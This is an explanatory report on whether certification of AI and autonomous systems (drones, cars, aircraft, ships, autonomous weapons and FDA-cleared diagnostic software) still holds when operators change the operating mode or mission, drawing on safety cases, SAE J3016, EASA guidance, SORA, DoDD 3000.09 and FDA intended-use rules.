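# Validating AI Across Operating Modes and Mission Types It Was Not Certified For

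## What a certificate covers and what a new role changes

AI systems that can hurt people, such as driving systems, drones and diagnostic software, usually need approval before use. Certification is a formal approval in which an authority decides that a system meets set requirements within stated limits. Developers mostly gather the evidence for that decision in one operating mode and on one type of task. Operators later want to use the system in other ways, such as with fewer people supervising it or for a task that nobody considered during testing. People in aviation, defence, medicine and road transport have all had to decide whether the original approval, and the safety argument behind it, still holds for the new use. Developers of general-purpose AI models now face the same problem.

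An imaginary inspection drone has three autonomy settings: the pilot flies it by hand, it flies itself while the pilot supervises and can take over, or it flies itself with no pilot watching. Each setting is an operating mode, which determines which tasks the drone does itself and which a person does or supervises. The owner has two jobs for the drone, checking irrigation pipes across empty farmland and checking the fronts of buildings along a crowded street. Each job is a mission, meaning the task together with its targets, surroundings and stakes. A role is one mode combined with one mission.

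Suppose an authority certifies the drone for supervised inspection of farmland, in daylight, in winds below ten metres per second. The limits on terrain, light and wind make up its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions that the designers built it for. The envelope is the full set of limits within which the approval holds, so it also includes the mode (supervised) and the mission (inspection). An owner who turns off supervision over the same field at noon on a still day is still inside the ODD but has left the envelope.

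### The argument behind the certificate

An assurance case, or safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated context. The argument is needed because test reports alone do not explain why they add up to safety. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) gives a similar definition, an argument that a system will work as intended for "a defined application in a defined environment". The standard, published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British community interest company, describes a way of drawing such arguments that originated at the University of York in the early 1990s.

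In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a rectangle holds a claim, called a goal. A parallelogram holds a strategy, the reasoning that links a claim to the smaller claims beneath it. A circle refers to an item of evidence. Solid-headed arrows show support, while hollow-headed arrows link claims and strategies to separate context boxes. In SCSC's worked example, the top claim is that a factory press is acceptably safe to operate within one particular plant, and three context boxes specify the design of the press, its operation and the plant.

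The drone's diagram could follow the same plan. Its top rectangle reads "Drone is acceptably safe to inspect farmland under a supervising pilot", with context boxes for the drone's design, the supervised mode, the inspection task and the farm. Below it, a parallelogram reads "Argument by addressing all identified hazards", with the list of hazards as its context. One claim below that is "Hazard of the drone falling on a person is sufficiently mitigated", which is supported by two smaller claims. The first is that a supervising pilot takes over in time after a fault, and its circle points to a report on trials with pilots. The second is that the ground under the flight path is clear of people, and its circle points to a survey of the farm.

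Now the owner switches the drone to its third mode, still over the farm. The trial report is still accurate, because the pilots in the trial did take over in time. But there is no longer a pilot, so the claim it supports is false, and the claim about falling drones loses one of its two supports. If the owner instead moves the supervised drone to the street, that claim loses its other support, because the survey describes different ground. The move also weakens the strategy, which relies on a list of hazards drawn up for farmland. A street has hazards that may be missing from the diagram, such as balconies, radio interference and a crowd that suddenly runs, and a reviewer who checked only the existing boxes would not find them.

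In both cases the context stopped being true first, and the evidence then no longer supported the claim. SCSC says that no claim has "universal validity" and that a reader can judge one only when its basis is clear. In GSN, a change of context is easy to miss because a context applies to the whole argument beneath the claim it is attached to, so the lower boxes need not repeat it. Someone who edits the context at the top may find nothing in those boxes to show which ones relied on the old wording.

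When evidence falls short of a claim, SCSC's guidance is to look for more and, if that fails, to weaken the claim and revisit every claim that depended on it. For a new role, looking for more evidence means revalidation, because the earlier evidence does not cover that role. Weakening the claim may lead the owner to give up the role. Redrawing the diagram with a new context but the old evidence does neither.

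### Levels belong to features

The most widely copied definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from road transport. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021) defines it as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system or feature thereof" is designed to work. These conditions include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent, though other restrictions can also apply. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that operates only within a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. The idea has since spread to other machines, and *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) adapts it to farming.

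J3016 is better known for its levels of driving automation. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and supervises. At Level 3 the system does all the driving within its ODD, but a person must be ready to take over when alerted. At Level 4 no one has to be ready, because the system can bring the vehicle to a stable stop by itself. Level 5 is the same, except that the system isn't limited to an ODD. The drone's three modes correspond roughly to Levels 0, 2 and 4.

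In J3016, a level of driving automation belongs to a feature while it is engaged, not to the whole car, even though people talk about "a Level 2 car". SAE International describes a single vehicle with Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 highway assistance, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking, much of it running on the same hardware and software. The driver can also switch everything off and drive at Level 0. No one can therefore say whether a car is safe at its level without naming the feature. The current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), rewords the short descriptions of the levels and keeps this rule. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2025), a driving-simulator study, makes the similar point that in daily use the level in force rises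 and falls as drivers engage and disengage features, and that this changing level matters more to their safety than a fixed label.

A level also reflects what the manufacturer intended, which may differ from what happens on the road. Under J3016, someone who falls asleep behind the wheel while a Level 3 feature is engaged still counts as the person ready to take over. A Level 4 feature under test also stays Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it and steps in. Both conventions make sense for a vocabulary, and SAE International stresses that J3016 is not a safety standard. But they can mislead in a safety argument, because test miles listed as Level 4 may include many moments when a human prevented a crash.

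### What an ODD leaves open

SAE International calls the division of work between user and system "orthogonal" to conditions such as weather, place and time. Its examples include a Level 2 feature for controlled-access freeways and a Level 3 feature for heavy traffic on designated freeways of the same type. The road can be the same, but the driver must constantly supervise the Level 2 feature and only wait for an alert from the Level 3 feature. SAE's J3016 therefore has a separate term, "usage specification", for a level combined with an operational design domain (ODD). The first edition used "driving mode" for the ODD itself, but SAE now advises against that usage as imprecise.

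Even a mode in which a human does everything has limits. Although J3016 does not count remote driving as automation, *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) gives it an ODD, on the grounds that the teleoperation system's capability restricts where it can work. The drone's hand-flown mode also needs an ODD if the pilot flies by video link.

J3016's levels cover the mission even less, because the driving task they describe excludes decisions about whether, when and where to go. Another of its examples is an automated truck that collects parts from a sea port and takes them by a set route to a distribution centre 30 miles away. Its ODD consists of the port, the roads on the route and daytime. If the owner loads the truck with chlorine instead of parts, the ODD stays the same, but a crash could release toxic gas.

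SAE left the list of conditions open, so a careful author can write some of the missing limits into it. "No people within fifty metres" is a valid operating condition and would keep the drone off the crowded street, but it would not record that the approval assumed a supervising pilot, or that the inspection was of pipes and not of masonry above a pavement. An author could stretch the ODD to include those too, but then the term would mean the whole envelope, and people already disagree about what it means. Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, collect six definitions, from "specific conditions" to everything a vehicle can meet on the road, and conclude that ODDs are not sufficient as the context of a safety case. They ask instead for three linked descriptions, covering the domain, the capabilities that the system exercises autonomously,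 and the scenarios it goes through to reach its objectives. EASA, the European aviation regulator, makes a different split and describes the operational domain in two layers.

MISRA, a consortium that publishes guidelines for vehicle software, sets the limits of a safety claim within the argument itself. Its *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) gives the top claim separate context boxes for intended usage, reasonably foreseeable misuse, intended parties and intended environments. The ODD appears only in the box for intended environments. The claim does not cover use outside these boxes. This arrangement is cleaner because intended usage has its own box, which a change of mission can violate. The box for intended parties is weaker because it records who may use the vehicle but not how much of the work they do.

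### Six roles and twelve switches

With three modes and two missions, the drone has 3 × 2 = 6 roles, and the certificate in the example covers one of them. The drone can also switch in flight from any of the three modes to either of the other two, which adds 3 × 2 = 6 switches, counting each direction separately. Each switch can happen over the farm or over the street, so there are 12 transitions. In general, *m* modes and *n* missions give *mn* roles and *m*(*m* − 1)*n* transitions. Adding a third mission would give the drone 9 roles and 18 transitions. Adding a fourth mode instead would give it 8 roles and 24 transitions, so new autonomy settings take more work to validate than they appear to.

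The argument needs to cover transitions separately because switching between two safe modes can itself be unsafe. SAE International gives the example of a Level 4 feature that drives in a fast convoy with small gaps between the vehicles. When the user asks to take the wheel, the feature may keep driving until it has left the convoy, since a human may be unable to drive safely at such distances. Handing the drone back to its pilot between two buildings presents the same difficulty.

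The eighteen items are a checklist and do not require eighteen test campaigns. Forbidding unwatched flight over the street removes one role and the four transitions into and out of it. But the count assumes that the mission stays the same during a flight. If the drone can pass from farm to street in the air, any of the six roles can follow any other, which makes 30 transitions.

### Conditions, people and purpose

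New roles differ from old ones in the conditions, in the division of work with humans, or in the purpose and its stakes. Each kind of change attacks a different part of the evidence, and a little algebra makes this visible. Let *f* be the number of serious faults per flight hour, *r* the share of faults from which a pilot recovers the drone, and *h* the chance that a falling drone injures someone. The expected number of injuries per hour is then

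*f* × (1 − *r*) × *h*.

In an invented example, the same drone, running the same software, has one fault per 1,000 hours on every mission. A supervising pilot recovers it nine times in ten. If it isn't recovered, the chance of injury is one in 1,000 over the farm and one in ten over the street. Supervised farm work, which the authority accepted, then causes one injury per ten million hours. Without the pilot, it causes one per million hours. The street mission causes one per 100,000 hours with a pilot and one per 10,000 without. That last rate is a thousand times the one the authority accepted.

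New conditions act mainly on *f*. Osborne and Hawkins tested the sensors of a delivery robot they were developing for an office building. The test objects were a cardboard box, a five-castor office chair and a transparent container under varied lighting, and no single sensor detected all three in every light. Conditions can also shift within the ODD. The operational profile is the share of use that falls in each kind of condition. If the drone used to fly mostly in calm air and now flies mostly in wind just under its maximum, that profile has changed, and the drone's average fault rate may climb.

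A new division of work affects *r*, and the figure for *r* may have come from a trial with attentive pilots. A new purpose affects *h*, but it also changes what counts as a failure. A leak that the drone misses on the farm wastes water, but a crack that it misses on a building can lead to masonry falling onto the pavement and injuring someone, and the formula doesn't include that injury.

The three factors are not independent, so an engineer cannot measure only the one that changed and keep the other two. A mission that seems to change only the stakes can change all three. Tall buildings can block satellite signals and raise *f*, and a drone that loses power twenty metres above a street reaches the ground in about two seconds, which leaves the pilot little time to react and lowers *r*. Osborne and Hawkins therefore require a fresh look at every element of the context whenever one of them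 changes. This rule is cautious, but the work it requires drives the search for alternatives.

Authorities in aviation and defence tend to approve each role of a system separately. Medical regulators approve a device for an intended use, the purpose for which it is marketed and reviewed. Some safety engineers try to reuse one safety argument across roles, for instance with SACE, a method from York for building safety cases for autonomous systems. Others rely on runtime assurance, in which an independent monitor watches the system in operation and switches it to a simpler safe behaviour when it nears a limit. It is uncertain whether anyone can set such limits for general-purpose AI models, whose missions nobody can list in advance. Supporters of these approaches disagree mainly about how far evidence carries over from one role to another, what happens when the human's part changes, and whether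 anyone notices that the role has changed.

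## The case for approving each role separately: aircraft, drones, ships and weapons

Aviation authorities approve aircraft only within stated limits, and an operator must provide new evidence before going beyond them. A certificate for one role therefore doesn't cover another, however well the aircraft has performed in the first. The case for this rule starts with how engineers set the limits, though a new approval can look wasteful when the aircraft and most of its software stay the same.

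### How an aircraft gets its limits

A flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and loads within which an aircraft may fly, and it is only one part of what an approval covers. US and European rules require the structure of a large airliner to withstand manoeuvres that load it with at least 2.5 times the aircraft's weight. Engineers multiply that load by 1.5 and show that the structure can carry this higher load for three seconds without breaking.

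Designers set an aircraft's top speed, the design dive speed, high enough to allow for an upset in which the aircraft, flying at its design cruising speed, descends 7.5 degrees more steeply for 20 seconds and then pulls out. Calculations must show that the aircraft is free of flutter up to 15 per cent above the dive speed, and test pilots dive the aircraft to check. The maximum operating speed, which airline crews may not deliberately exceed, is well below the dive speed.

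Flutter is a vibration of the wing or tail that draws energy from the air. The air damps it below a critical speed, but above that speed the vibration can grow until the structure breaks within seconds. Years of smooth flights below the critical speed are no evidence that flying above it is safe. Software that works in one set of conditions can also fail in another. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 while running code that had worked on Ariane 4, which had a different flight path.

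Aviation has long set limits on an aircraft's crew and purpose as well as on physical conditions. Besides speeds and loads, a flight manual gives the minimum crew, which the manufacturer has to justify by workload, and the permitted kinds of operation, such as flying at night, by instruments or into icing conditions. An airline that puts one pilot in an aircraft certified for two is outside the approved limits, even if the weather is perfect and every system works.

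The rule matters even more for a change of role, because engineers cannot add a safety margin. They can test an aircraft slightly beyond its top speed, but they cannot test a system slightly beyond a role such as supervised farm inspection, because roles do not lie on a scale. The rule also makes the operator show that a new use is safe, so the regulator does not have to show that it is dangerous before stopping it. The regulator can therefore object without knowing how the system would fail, which is an advantage with machine learning because often nobody knows.

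### Twin-engine flights over oceans

Authorities can change such limits. One example is ETOPS, the rules for flying twin-engine airliners far from an airport. From 1953, US rules kept these aircraft within 60 minutes of a suitable airport at single-engine speed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to allow 120 minutes in 1985, and in 1988 it created a way to get approval for 180. Some types can now fly 330 minutes away or more.

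Each extension depended on evidence about how often engines shut down in flight. Under current US rules, the permitted shutdown rate falls as the diversion distance grows. If the remaining engine has a constant failure rate of *λ* per hour and the diversion lasts *T* hours, the chance that it fails during the diversion is roughly *λT*.

| Longest diversion | Permitted shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours | Chance of losing the second engine on the longest diversion |
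|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | about 1 in 17,000 |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 | about 1 in 18,000 |

If the FAA had kept the first rate for 330-minute diversions, the last figure would be about 1 in 3,600. The stricter rates more than make up for the longer flights. Each airline also needs its own approval, which covers areas such as maintenance and crew training, because carelessness can make a reliable engine unreliable.

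Authorities can later tighten these limits. In 2018 the FAA cut the permitted diversion for Boeing 787s with certain Rolls-Royce engines from 330 minutes to 140. After one engine shuts down, the other has to run at high power for hours, which in these engines could make compressor blades vibrate and crack. The simple formula assumes that the second engine fails at its usual rate, but that was wrong for these aircraft because a long diversion uses the engine differently from normal flight.

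ETOPS is a favourable case for widening an approval. The decision depends mainly on one number, and an hour of cruising wears an engine about as much near an airport as far from one, so old evidence counts towards the new limit. Boeing won 180-minute approval for the 777 before it entered service in 1995 by using a long test programme in place of airline experience. An AI system that moves from pipes to building fronts has no equivalent single number.

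### EASA's levels and the tasks behind them

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has drafted the most detailed version of this approach for AI. The second issue of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning, published in March 2024, asks an applicant to begin with a concept of operations. This describes who will use the system, which tasks each party does, and what happens in a series of scenarios, including ones where the system is not working properly. The safety assessment starts from that description, so changing the description undermines the assessment.

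The concept paper describes operating conditions at two levels. The operational domain (OD) covers the whole system and is close to what car makers call an operational design domain (ODD). EASA uses ODD only for the machine-learning component, whose conditions need finer detail because engineers use them to choose the training and test data. For the inspection drone, the OD might specify daylight and winds below ten metres per second. The ODD for its crack detector would add the angle of the sun, the distance to the surface and image sharpness.

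Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, point out that the finer ODD must also record how common each of these values is. A change of mission can then show up in the ODD even when the OD looks unchanged. The light over the street may be within the same limits as the light over the farm, but glass and pale stone reflect it in ways that were rare among the farm images. The approach is demanding, and Werner and colleagues found little guidance from the regulator on how to get from the first layer to the second. They developed their own method and tried it on a mid-air collision avoidance system.

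The concept paper also sorts AI systems by how much authority the human user keeps.

| Level | What the system does | Authority of the user | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full | Predicting how fast an aircraft will climb |
| 1B | Supports a decision | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency |
| 2A | Carries out actions under the user's direction | Full | Setting the aircraft up for landing |
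| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision, sharing tasks with the user | Partial | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A | Decides and acts, while a person can override it after an alert | Limited | One operator overseeing a fleet of drones |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | None | A drone that nobody is watching |

A level alone does not specify the AI's tasks, so EASA also defines an allocation scheme, which is the full set of tasks the AI may be given, and an allocation pattern, which is the set it holds at a given moment. For an AI system that manages an aircraft's altitude, the scheme could include moving the horizontal control surfaces, extending the flaps, setting an altitude for the autopilot and setting thrust. The system might have one pattern for the climb, when it holds most of these tasks, and another for the cruise, when it perhaps controls only speed.

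At any moment, each task belongs to either the pilot or the AI, so four tasks can be divided in up to 2⁴ = 16 patterns. At Level 2A, the designers fix the patterns in advance. If they choose one for climb and one for cruise, they have to test two patterns and the two switches between them. At Level 2B, the pilot and the AI can reassign tasks as they go, so in principle there are 16 patterns and 16 × 15 = 240 switches to test. Many of these will never happen, but the applicant has to explain why.

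A system can therefore move from Level 2A to Level 2B without gaining a new task. Its scheme stays the same, but the patterns are no longer fixed, the user has given up some authority, and the user and the system must now keep each other informed about what they are doing. Evidence that the AI performs each task well doesn't cover these changes. Moving from 2B to 3A changes the user's role again, from supervising constantly to stepping in after an alert. The task list can stay the same here too, so it is a poor guide to whether an approval still holds.

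EASA also assigns each system a single fixed level, the highest it can reach with its full capability. For cars, SAE International instead assigns a level to whichever feature is engaged. Under EASA's approach, an owner can't lower a system's level by promising to use only its supervised setting. The imaginary drone has a setting in which no pilot watches, so the whole drone counts as Level 3B. Issue 2 does not cover Level 3, but the manufacturer could submit a version without the unsupervised setting. The fixed level determines how much assurance work the applicant must do. It doesn't prove that every lower mode is safe, since each gives the human a different job.

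The concept paper is also limited to models that stop learning before approval. For now, it keeps machine learning out of the most critical functions. In aircraft, components that learned from labelled examples may not contain items at the two highest assurance levels, A and B. EASA set this restriction because it has little operating experience and because nobody has yet settled on an accepted way to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives.

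### Systems with no one in the cockpit

In June 2026, EASA (2026) opened a proposed third issue of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. It extends the guidance to Level 3, where the user may be remote or absent, and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's account of the opening chapters, describes two ways of replacing the person who used to monitor the system. Under remote oversight, someone steps in only when the system raises an alert. Delegated oversight gives the monitoring to a separate system, similar to the runtime monitors that some engineers prefer over separate approvals.

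The same account describes two ways to make an approval easier to widen. Developers could run a system in "shadow operations" to collect data from real use, which could provide for AI some of what airline experience provided for ETOPS. An applicant who shows that a system makes flying safer overall could also qualify for a required assurance level one step lower, though never for the most catastrophic kinds of failure. A safety benefit shown in one role may not exist in another, so this reduction should lapse when the role changes.

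Pilots have objected from the other side. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants humans to remain the only decision-makers and warns against rules that could be read as giving operational authority to AI. These critics see separate approval of Level 3 as a route to giving AI authority it should not yet have. The rule can require evidence for a pilotless role, but it cannot settle this dispute, because whether any amount of evidence would be enough depends partly on what passengers and crews will accept.

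None of this is binding yet. In November 2025 EASA published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, which sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. It covers Levels 1 and 2. Comments closed in March 2026, but as of September EASA had not yet published its responses, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, from Avionics and Testing Innovations, gave 2026 as the date for this second proposal, but it had not appeared as of September.

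The industry standard meant to accompany these rules, ED-324/ARP6983, is also late. SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE have been working on it since 2019. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with a companion report on reinforcement learning due six months later.

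Werner and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that aviation had no certification process for AI-based systems. There is no standard process, but EASA has applied its concept papers to individual certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a design that the existing rules do not cover. For now, approval is separate because each applicant negotiates its own terms.

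### One drone, two missions

Drone regulators can already adjust their demands to the mission using the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities. SORA scores each planned operation separately for the danger to people on the ground and the danger of hitting a crewed aircraft. Together, the two scores set a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL), from I to VI, which determines how much the operator has to prove.

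In version 2.5, the ground score depends on the drone's size, its top speed and the number of people living or moving below. Suppose the inspection drone is less than a metre across and flies slower than 25 metres per second. Its ground score is 2 over farmland with fewer than five people per square kilometre. Each tenfold rise in density adds one point, so its score is 6 over a city district with 20,000 people per square kilometre.

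The air score runs from a to d. Low flight in uncontrolled airspace usually scores b over the countryside and c over a city, where helicopters are more common. JARUS combines the two scores in a table, which for ground scores from 2 to 7 comes down to a simple formula:

SAIL = the larger of (ground score − 1) and *A*,

where *A* is 1, 2, 4 or 6 for air scores a, b, c and d. The farm mission gets the larger of 1 and 2, which is SAIL II. The street mission gets the larger of 5 and 4, which is SAIL V. It is the same drone with the same software.

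At SAIL II, the owner can meet many of the safety objectives by declaring that they are met, and need not show that the manufacturer is competent. At SAIL V, the owner must show the manufacturer's competence to a high standard, with checks by an outside body, and in the European Union the drone itself needs a type certificate, as an airliner does. Hiring scaffolding may cost a small inspection company less than meeting the SAIL V requirements.

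The owner can also try to lower the scores. A good parachute takes one point off the ground score, which brings the street mission down to SAIL IV. A better one takes off two points, but the mission stays at SAIL IV because the air score now determines the level. To reach SAIL III, the owner would also have to persuade the authority that no crewed aircraft flies within a few metres of a building's front, and that the air score should therefore be cut to "a". The owner can use this calculation to decide which further evidence is worth paying for.

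SORA is less sensitive to a change of mode. If the owner keeps the drone over the farm but stops watching it, neither score changes, because the population below and the air traffic are the same. The authority still accounts for the change elsewhere in the assessment, because keeping the drone in sight counts as a way of avoiding other aircraft, and the owner now needs a substitute. Version 2.0 raised the ground score when a drone flew beyond its pilot's sight. The newer version estimates the number of people at risk more directly, but its main score changes far more when the drone moves over a street than when its pilot stops watching it.

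### Ships with some automated functions

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, treats ship autonomy function by function. Its code for autonomous ships, the MASS Code of May 2026, applies to individual functions on crewed ships as well as uncrewed ones. If a fully crewed cargo ship has automated navigation and an ordinary engine room, the code covers the navigation.

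Assessing each ship function separately prevents an owner from arguing that having people on board makes autonomy irrelevant. A crew may be asleep, or busy with the cargo, while the ship steers itself. It also limits the work, because automating one function does not reopen the approval of the others. The weakness is that functions interact. A navigation system that plans a sharp turn relies on the engines to respond, so anyone assessing navigation alone has to state their assumptions about the engine room. The IMO's code for autonomous ships is voluntary for now, and the IMO plans to follow it with a binding version.

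### Weapons and the duty to ask again

The clearest statement of the rule is in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 directive. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. With some exceptions, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it.

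A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review, at both stages, if it differs substantially in its algorithms, its intended missions or environments, its targets, or the countermeasures an enemy may use against it. The difference must be large enough "to fall outside the scope of what was previously approved". All of these except the algorithms can change without any change to the software. The enemy controls the countermeasures, so a weapon that reliably recognises tanks may stop doing so once the enemy starts to build decoys.

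The list does not mention how closely an operator supervises the weapon, even though the operator's role was central when Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Elsewhere, the directive does consider supervision. A weapon that defends a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attack can skip the senior review, provided that an operator supervises it and it fires at objects, not people. But if a weapon has already passed a senior review, none of the five conditions explicitly covers a later reduction in its supervision.

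The directive handles modes much as the European concept paper does. If a weapon can work both autonomously and semi-autonomously (firing only at targets an operator has selected), the directive treats it as an autonomous weapon. The testing rules go further than the European ones in one respect. Engineers have to identify any new "operating state" that a software change creates, and each new state can require extra tests. They also keep a table of which states can follow which. Changes to that table may require new operational tests of the whole weapon, so the U.S. Department of Defense treats a new switch between two familiar modes as a possible hazard.

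Commanders who change a weapon's role must ask for approval, as must engineers who change the machine. Suppose a ship's gun shoots down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision, a use that is exempt from the senior review. If the commander wants the gun to pick out and attack vehicles on the shore, the exemption no longer applies, and the commander needs specific approval first.

The 2023 wording was apparently still in use in July 2026, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the department should update its definitions and complained that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. That disagreement affects the rule because an office that classes its weapon as semi-autonomous never has to consider whether a change is substantial.

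### Cost, delay and the word "substantially"

Each separate approval costs money, and the total grows quickly with the number of roles. Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* reports that aviation companies are considering whether the costs of the new European framework will slow development or hurt their competitive position. The expense is hardest to justify for unusual roles. A rescue service that wants to use an inspection drone to look for survivors may need it for only ten flights a year.

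Regulators reply that the work should match the risk. In a paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA (2026) calls proportionality a "cornerstone" and applies it to software tools as well as aircraft. If someone fully and independently checks a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification. Under SORA, the farm mission is exempt from most of the requirements that apply to the street mission, which shows that proportionality can work in practice. The argument is weaker for the rescue service because its mission is both dangerous and rare, so the evidence is expensive and there are few flights to spread the cost over.

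Delay is a more serious objection in wartime, because people can die while a useful weapon waits for approval. In November 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued new counter-drone guidance. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that it was meant to reform the department's historically lengthy approvals for counter-drone weapons. Directive 3000.09 probably causes little of that delay. Many of these weapons defend bases or ships against fast drone attacks, so they already skip the senior review if an operator supervises them. They still go through the ordinary processes for buying and fielding weapons.

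The directive also lets the deputy secretary of defence waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the section on testing, so the weapon should still go through trials. Skipping the review rather than the tests is a sensible way to save time, since approval from three officials adds little to safety if nobody has tested the weapon. But urgent needs often come from a new enemy tactic or a new theatre of war, when old test results are least reliable. A waiver can then bypass the officials most likely to ask whether the new tests were realistic.

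The delays to the European rules, including a standard that is still a draft after seven years, show how hard it is to agree on evidence for machine learning in general, but they do not show that approving one more role for one system would take as long. The delays still hurt applicants, who have to collect data before they know what an authority will accept.

The word "substantially" is also vague, because the directive sets no threshold for it, such as a percentage of new targets or a number of changed lines of code. A fixed number would be easy to apply but also easy to get round, since one changed line can matter more than ten thousand others. The department relies on procedure instead. A working group of policy, legal, testing and military staff can advise on whether a weapon needs the review. Officials who use one of the exemptions are supposed to record that decision before development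 and again before fielding.

This helps, but the working group gives that advice only when asked. The office that wants the new role usually makes the first judgement, and it has reasons to conclude that the change is small. Boeing's expansion of a flight-control function on the 737 MAX is a civilian example of how such a judgement can go wrong.

The directive also makes "substantially" less vague by tying it to the scope of the earlier approval. A move to a city is plainly outside an approval for "finding armoured vehicles in open desert, with a supervising operator", but almost no change would be outside an approval for "ground targets". Much therefore depends on how narrowly the officials wrote the first approval, and a developer who expects to want more roles later has reason to ask for broad wording. EASA's two-layer description gives an authority some protection against this, because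 an applicant must show data for each condition it adds to the ODD. The directive requires realistic tests before fielding, but it does not similarly tie the amount of evidence to the breadth of the approved missions.

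## Approval by intended use in medicine

The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews each medical device for its intended use and for narrower indications for use, which specify the disease or condition and the patients. These statements often define both the mission and the operating mode. For example, "Helps a radiologist find lung nodules in adults" specifies what the software looks for and in whom, and implies that a radiologist still reads the scan.

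Most AI devices reach the US market through a route called 510(k), according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and test performance to one already on sale. A device with a new intended use has no equivalent, so it needs a fuller review, either through a De Novo request for a new type of device with low or moderate risk or through premarket approval for the riskiest devices.

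The same logic applies to changes to a device already on sale. Under a regulation that the FDA quotes in its guidance on changed devices, a manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, such as a new design or material. It also needs one for "a major change or modification in the intended use", even if the software is unchanged. The words "significantly" and "major" are as open to interpretation as the Pentagon's "substantially", and here too the party that wants the change is the first to judge whether it meets the threshold.

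### Moving a scan up the queue

A large vessel occlusion is a blockage in one of the brain's main arteries and a common cause of stroke. Several companies sell software that alerts a specialist to suspected blockages in brain scans. An early product, Viz.ai's ContaCT, received De Novo authorisation from the FDA in February 2018. According to its indications, listed in a database of FDA records run by the medical software consultancy Innolitics, ContaCT can notify a specialist but should not be relied on to "make or confirm diagnosis". The specialist can preview compressed images on a phone but must open the full images on a proper viewer before deciding on care.

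The software does the same computation whether a hospital uses it to sort scans or to diagnose strokes, but the two uses differ in what happens to the scans it doesn't flag. Suppose that 100 patients have a blockage, the software flags 80 of them, and a radiologist recognises 95 per cent of the blockages on the scans they read. If radiologists read every scan and the flags only change the order, they miss 5 patients. If they read only the flagged scans, they find 95 per cent of 80, which is 76, and miss 24. A sensitivity of 80 per cent may therefore be good enough for sorting scans but dangerous for diagnosis.

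In 2022 the FDA wrote to health care providers because real-world use suggested that some of them did not know about this limit. The letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, warned that an unflagged scan may still contain a blockage and that misuse could lead to injury or death. It also told providers to check which arteries each product covers, because manufacturers may not have designed or tested their software for all of them.

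The FDA applies the same principle when a manufacturer adds a second function to an algorithm. In one of its hypothetical examples, software checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious X-rays up the queue. The manufacturer retrains it on the same images to detect collapsed lungs as well, which it does just as accurately. The software is still used for triage on the same X-rays, but the manufacturer needs a new submission before selling the new function.

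### The envelope of IDx-DR

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the images. It detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph both eyes, and the software reports whether the disease is more than mild. Patients whose result is positive should see an eye specialist, and the others should be tested again later.

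| Part of the envelope | What the FDA authorised | A use outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | More than mild diabetic retinopathy | Checking the same photographs for glaucoma |
| Patients | Adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy | Following a patient already under treatment |
| Camera | Topcon NW400, a tabletop model | A handheld camera |
| Mode | The software gives the result and a health care provider acts on it | Patients testing themselves at home |

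The evidence came from a trial at ten US primary care sites, reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes, aged 22 or over. It excluded anyone with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, and anyone whose retina had been treated with laser, injections or surgery. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye operated the cameras after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, stereoscopic images of the same eyes, and specialist graders assessed those images without seeing the software's results.

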